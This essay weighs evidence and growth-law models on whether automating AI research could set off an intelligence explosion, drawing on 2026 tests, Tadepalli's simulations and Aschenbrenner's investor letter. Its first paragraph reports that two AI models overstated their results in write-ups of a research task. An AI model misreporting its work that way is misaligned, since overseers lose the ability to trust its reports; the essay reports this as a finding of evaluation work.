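Tests that give AI the whole research job have gone much worse. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior knowledge of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

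Fable 5 made METR's participants 1.8 times faster at speeding up a script. It greatly helps a person who has a clear target, but it was nearly useless when it had to find the idea itself.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a tiny sample, but the pattern is consistent with what Epoch AI found.

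Judging research ideas seems especially hard for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the best model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing, but the gap to humans is probably real. Newer models have not closed that gap. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test on them in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two scored near chance and one below it.

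Aschenbrenner's answer to the shortage of chips relies partly on AI having superhuman intuition about experiments. *TASTE* tests a related skill on safety proposals, and its results show no sign of that intuition yet. A lab could train a model specifically to predict experimental results, as he suggests, but none of these tests covers such a model.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) similarly relays an account from inside Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

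### Does the last tenth set the pace?

If people keep choosing the research directions for years, then under the strict formula a lab that had automated 90 percent of its work could produce at most ten times its former output. But the formula doesn't allow for extra work on one task making up for a shortage on another, which often happens in practice. A lab with few good judges of ideas could implement many more ideas and see which ones work, if it had enough chips.

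Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this by treating research tasks as complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI labour is unlimited, research output can then rise to:

(1 / share left to people)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

With an elasticity of 0.61, the exponent is 1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.56. At 90 percent automation, the ceiling is therefore 10^2.56, or about 370 times the output of people alone. With an elasticity of zero, the exponent is 1, as in the strict case.

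| Share automated | Ceiling in the strict case | Ceiling at an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 22 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy and considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.3, the ceiling for 90 percent automation would be 27-fold. Reaching the ceiling takes an enormous amount of AI labour. With an elasticity of 0.61 and a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, output at 90 percent automation rises 68-fold.

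Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the research output it gives is not the same as progress. An elasticity of 0.77 between labour and compute is about the lowest that permits Aschenbrenner's ten-fold pace. At that value, 370 times the research labour would make progress six times as fast, and ten times the labour would make it 2.6 times as fast. Aschenbrenner's figure of three times or more, for a lab that is over 90 percent automated, falls between these speeds. It is a reasonable guess, at least if the compute bottleneck is no tighter than his ten-fold pace allows.

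The table's top row fits the evidence less well. With 26 percent of tasks automated, labour could rise at most 2.2-fold, far below the ten-fold increase Cotra infers. The most likely reason is that AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, whereas the model treats each task as either open to AI or closed to it.

### Taking over tasks and getting cheaper at them

Tadepalli mainly asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. He finds that AI has to take over more tasks, which he calls capability, while also doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already has, which he calls efficiency.

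If AI only becomes more efficient, AI labour becomes abundant on the tasks it can already do, and the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only becomes more capable, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour. Ideas also get harder to find, and whether research can keep up depends on the slower of the two kinds of improvement.

For the two conditions to hold, doubling cumulative research must at least double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that human tasks impose.

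Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed task fell about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, which is barely enough.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes 50 percent of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute. By these estimates, one doubling of research raises the human ceiling by 3.45 doublings, or 11-fold, which is far more than enough.

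All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. In 49 percent of the simulations, both conditions held and an explosion followed. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, and only capability did in 7 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent of simulations.

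That supports Aschenbrenner's view that the long tail will delay the explosion without stopping it. People always remain in the model, but progress can accelerate indefinitely as long as their share keeps shrinking fast enough. If AI took over research entirely, as he expects, only the efficiency condition would remain.

But the result depends on the assumption that tasks are hard for AI because they are long. Choosing between two research proposals is a fairly short task, and models are still bad at it. If such judgment makes up a tenth of research and AI never learns it, the human share stops shrinking at a tenth, and the acceleration eventually ends. The ceiling of 370 still leaves room for a very large increase in research output before then.

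### The letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner now thinks the acceleration has begun. In a 167-page letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he forecast that 2027 could bring roughly three years of AI progress. According to 晓静's (2026) report for Tencent's technology channel, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, his fund's model gives a range of two to six years at the 2024 pace. He estimates that algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast as before, and overall progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

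If chips keep contributing half an OOM a year, making three years of overall progress in one would require algorithms to contribute two and a half OOMs, five times their old pace. That fits the 2024 schedule, which had a speedup of three times or more in 2027/28 and ten times or more a year later. But to get from a speedup of two or three times to five, AI would probably have to take over much of the work it failed at in the 2026 tests.

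Some of the letter's evidence concerns how much work the labs give to AI. For example, agents at OpenAI's research organisation now put in about eight days of work for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. But a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's. The letter's evidence for the speed-up comes partly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the letter isn't independent confirmation.

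Aschenbrenner also has a large financial stake in the forecast. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Is Now Building Itself* that Anthropic is his fund's largest holding in a private company and that the fund had just lost 65 percent in a quarter. Aschenbrenner was writing to investors after that loss, so he had to give them a reason to stay.

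## Ideas that get harder to find

Progress could slow even after AI had taken over every research task, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Aschenbrenner, who did economics research before he worked on AI, accepts this. He agrees with the model his critics use but thinks their numbers are wrong.

### The growth law

The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

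growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and I is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much progress at any one time speeds up with extra effort. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, and θ is a constant.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency has grown steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this shortcut in 2020 to study industries from farming to semiconductors, and found that steady progress required ever more research.

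While people do the research, a low r only means that labs have to keep hiring. Once AI does it, doubling the efficiency of the methods lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so I is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as A grows if r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β, and falls toward zero if r is below 1.

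Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI system that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two systems.

- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Here r is about 0.6.
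- If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Here r is about 1.7, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the second, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

Nobody expects progress to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that reaching infinity in a finite time would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If every round took at least a week, progress could become very fast but would stay finite. This is no great problem for Aschenbrenner, who needs only five orders of magnitude.

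### Would automation merely sustain the pace?

Aschenbrenner calls it "bizarre" to assume that automation would provide exactly enough researchers to keep progress at its present rate. He estimates that a lab with hundreds of researchers in 2024 might need thousands four years later to keep up its pace, far fewer than the 100 million that automation might provide.

Aschenbrenner is right that an exact match is unlikely. Under the growth law, a million times the effort speeds up progress immediately unless λ is close to zero, which would take a severe shortage of something else, such as chips. But a critic's objection doesn't depend on an exact match, because the surplus of researchers shrinks as ideas get harder to find. If r is 2, sustaining half an OOM a year requires effort to grow 1.8-fold annually, and a million-fold increase would cover 24 years of that growth. If r is 0.3, effort has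 to grow 46-fold annually, and the same increase would cover less than four years.

Steady progress wouldn't have to be a coincidence either. Forethought suggests that people might put up barriers when AI progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with COVID lockdowns. Ord also warns that "knife-edge" arguments depend on the chosen formula. An outcome that needs one exact exponent in Jones's law may be ordinary under another law.

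### A hundred-fold gain from ten times the staff

Whether progress would soon fizzle out depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Aschenbrenner estimates r from recent history. At half an order of magnitude a year, efficiency improves 100-fold in four years. He thinks the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps ten-fold in that time, from tens of people to hundreds. If ten times the effort produced a 100-fold gain, r is 2. The next 100-fold gain would then provide 100 times as many automated researchers, when only ten times as many would be needed to sustain progress.

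This leaves out experiment compute. Labs' chips multiplied during those years too, and some of the progress he credits to staff must have come from them. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from late 2022 allow a correction:

- Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold.
- With a weight of two thirds on compute, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which is 1.15 in natural logarithms.
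- Efficiency grew about three-fold a year, or 1.1 in natural logarithms.
- r is therefore 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

Counting staff alone, the same figures give 1.3. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 also counted only staff.

In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so extra labour counts for only a third as much and r falls to about 0.32. Aschenbrenner's own figures don't help his case much. If experiment compute grew 100-fold in four years, as training compute did, and staff grew ten-fold, r is 1.2, or 0.4 with chips fixed.

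Dividing by three assumes that better algorithms do nothing to relieve the shortage of compute. If they let a lab run proportionally more useful experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues, the figure is 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 for the feedback to sustain itself.

The estimate of efficiency growth matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list figures ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to ten-fold a year for every stage of building a model. At ten-fold, r would be 2 after all, or 0.67 with chips fixed. Ho and Whitfill add that counting academics would raise r, because their numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

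### Estimates from other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software with longer records. Forethought gives these central estimates:

| Software | What it does | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Recognises images | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns games by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Find solutions to logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | Finds the best plan within given limits | 1.1 |
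| Chess engines | Play chess | 0.8 |

The 90 percent range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data can't show whether the true value is above or below 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a typical value of 1.25 from this research.

These estimates have the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's. Erdil and colleagues warn that anyone who measures research effort by the number of researchers may miss growth in the compute used for experiments. They add that often no available measure of effort fits past progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect.

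Forethought raises its estimate of r for AI to between 1 and 4, because the data mostly cover the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard. They leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, each of which might double r. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab with fixed chips, because past researchers could pick the easy ideas at each new scale of computing and this lab could not. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range includes both progress that soon fizzles out and progress that keeps accelerating.

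### A burst without a chain reaction

Aschenbrenner's fallback is a large one-time gain, which does not require r to be above 1. He compares it to a country that raises its spending on science from 1 to 20 percent of GDP. Growth would be much faster for decades before eventually returning to its old rate.

Under the growth law, a million-fold increase in effort, or six OOMs, lets efficiency rise by 6 × r OOMs before progress slows to today's pace. A gain of five OOMs therefore requires an r of about 0.83. With an r of 0.32, the gain is about two OOMs, or roughly 80-fold.

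That sum leaves out the extra researchers a lab could run as its methods improved. Including them changes the formula to 6r/(1 − r), so an r of 0.45 is enough for five OOMs.

| r | OOMs from the million-fold increase alone | OOMs including the extra researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.67 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 0.83 | 5.0 | 29 |

The higher figures in the last column shouldn't be taken literally, since the law sets no limit on how efficient algorithms can become. It also includes the number of researchers but not how clever they are. If one brilliant automated researcher is worth a thousand ordinary ones, the table's figures are too pessimistic.

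The table would be far too optimistic if compute were a tight bottleneck. It assumes that extra labour keeps helping at the same rate up to a million-fold increase. Suppose instead that chips are so scarce that a million times the labour yields only ten times the total research effort. The six OOMs of effort become one, and with an r of 0.96, progress returns to today's pace after about one OOM of efficiency gains. That is close to Epoch AI's prediction of an explosion that ends before efficiency has improved ten-fold. The explosion could last longer only if the same chips could run more experiments.

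The table also omits the speed of the burst. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and efficiency initially doubles in a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so efficiency improves about 30-fold in just under a year. That is one and a half OOMs, or three times the usual pace of algorithmic progress. This is a lot of progress for an explosion that fizzles, but it is well short of the five OOMs in Aschenbrenner's headline claim.

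### Is the loop strong enough already?

Cunningham and colleagues look for signs of a self-sustaining acceleration in present AI, with people still doing much of the research. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The returns to research, which they put at about 1, because efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year.
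- The number of index points gained for each unit of growth in efficiency. They estimate 6.5 per natural-log unit, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one more index point.

The third number must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. At that rate, the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency roughly double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

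To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. The researchers think this is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing, so the average may understate what the newest models add.

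The threshold depends heavily on r. If r were 2, as Aschenbrenner thinks, the threshold would drop to about 8 percent, and the estimate of 9 percent would already exceed it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple calculation gives a similar gap. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a four-fold gain in staff productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold. That is 3 percent per point, or a fifth of what is needed, and a two-fold gain in productivity gives about a tenth.

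In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) sums up Naam's other reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

Later evidence counts against Naam's last point. He was writing in September 2026, weeks before METR concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no strong diminishing returns so far. METR's assessment is the best reply to Naam, although Smith notes that it relied on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, which outsiders can't check.

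It is only a partial reply, because AI can double the pace of progress without the acceleration sustaining itself, just as a better microscope can speed up biology without leading to ever better microscopes. Cotra makes the same condition explicit, writing that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on r and the gain per index point, and neither can be inferred from METR's doubling alone.

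The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Smith presents this as evidence against an explosion, but rising costs would prevent one only if they rose faster than AI's contribution to research. In Forethought's example of an explosion, every doubling also takes more papers than the one before.

On the other side, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models to improve at AI research as they have at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 they were solving famous open problems. Patel argues that AI research likewise has plenty of easy discoveries left and results that a computer can check. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do. But checking an idea for training a large model can require many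 chips, whereas checking a proof takes little computing power.

### How much room is left

Even a strong feedback loop would stop at the limits of what algorithms can do. Aschenbrenner's reason for ruling out 25 OOMs applies only to the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4. He notes that better methods might produce results that would take 25 more OOMs of hardware with today's methods. Ruling out 25 is also little evidence about whether five are possible, since the practical limit could be almost anywhere below 25.

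He expects five more largely because labs gained five in the last decade, but their training runs were growing enormously at the time. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of gains that depend on scale, in which an AI's capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, improving them further adds nothing until the lab gets more chips, however many researchers it has.

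Aschenbrenner cites the brain's efficiency, which suggests room for improvement of three or four orders of magnitude. He also points out that people differ widely in intelligence despite having very similar brains, so small changes in design may matter a great deal. Neither fact shows that researchers could find the better designs using today's chips.

Some improvements will run out much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. AI is especially good at this kind of work because the results are easy to check, whereas a new network design is much harder to evaluate. They therefore expect growth to come in spurts, with AI quickly exhausting the improvements it is good at finding and progress then slowing until it learns to find the others.
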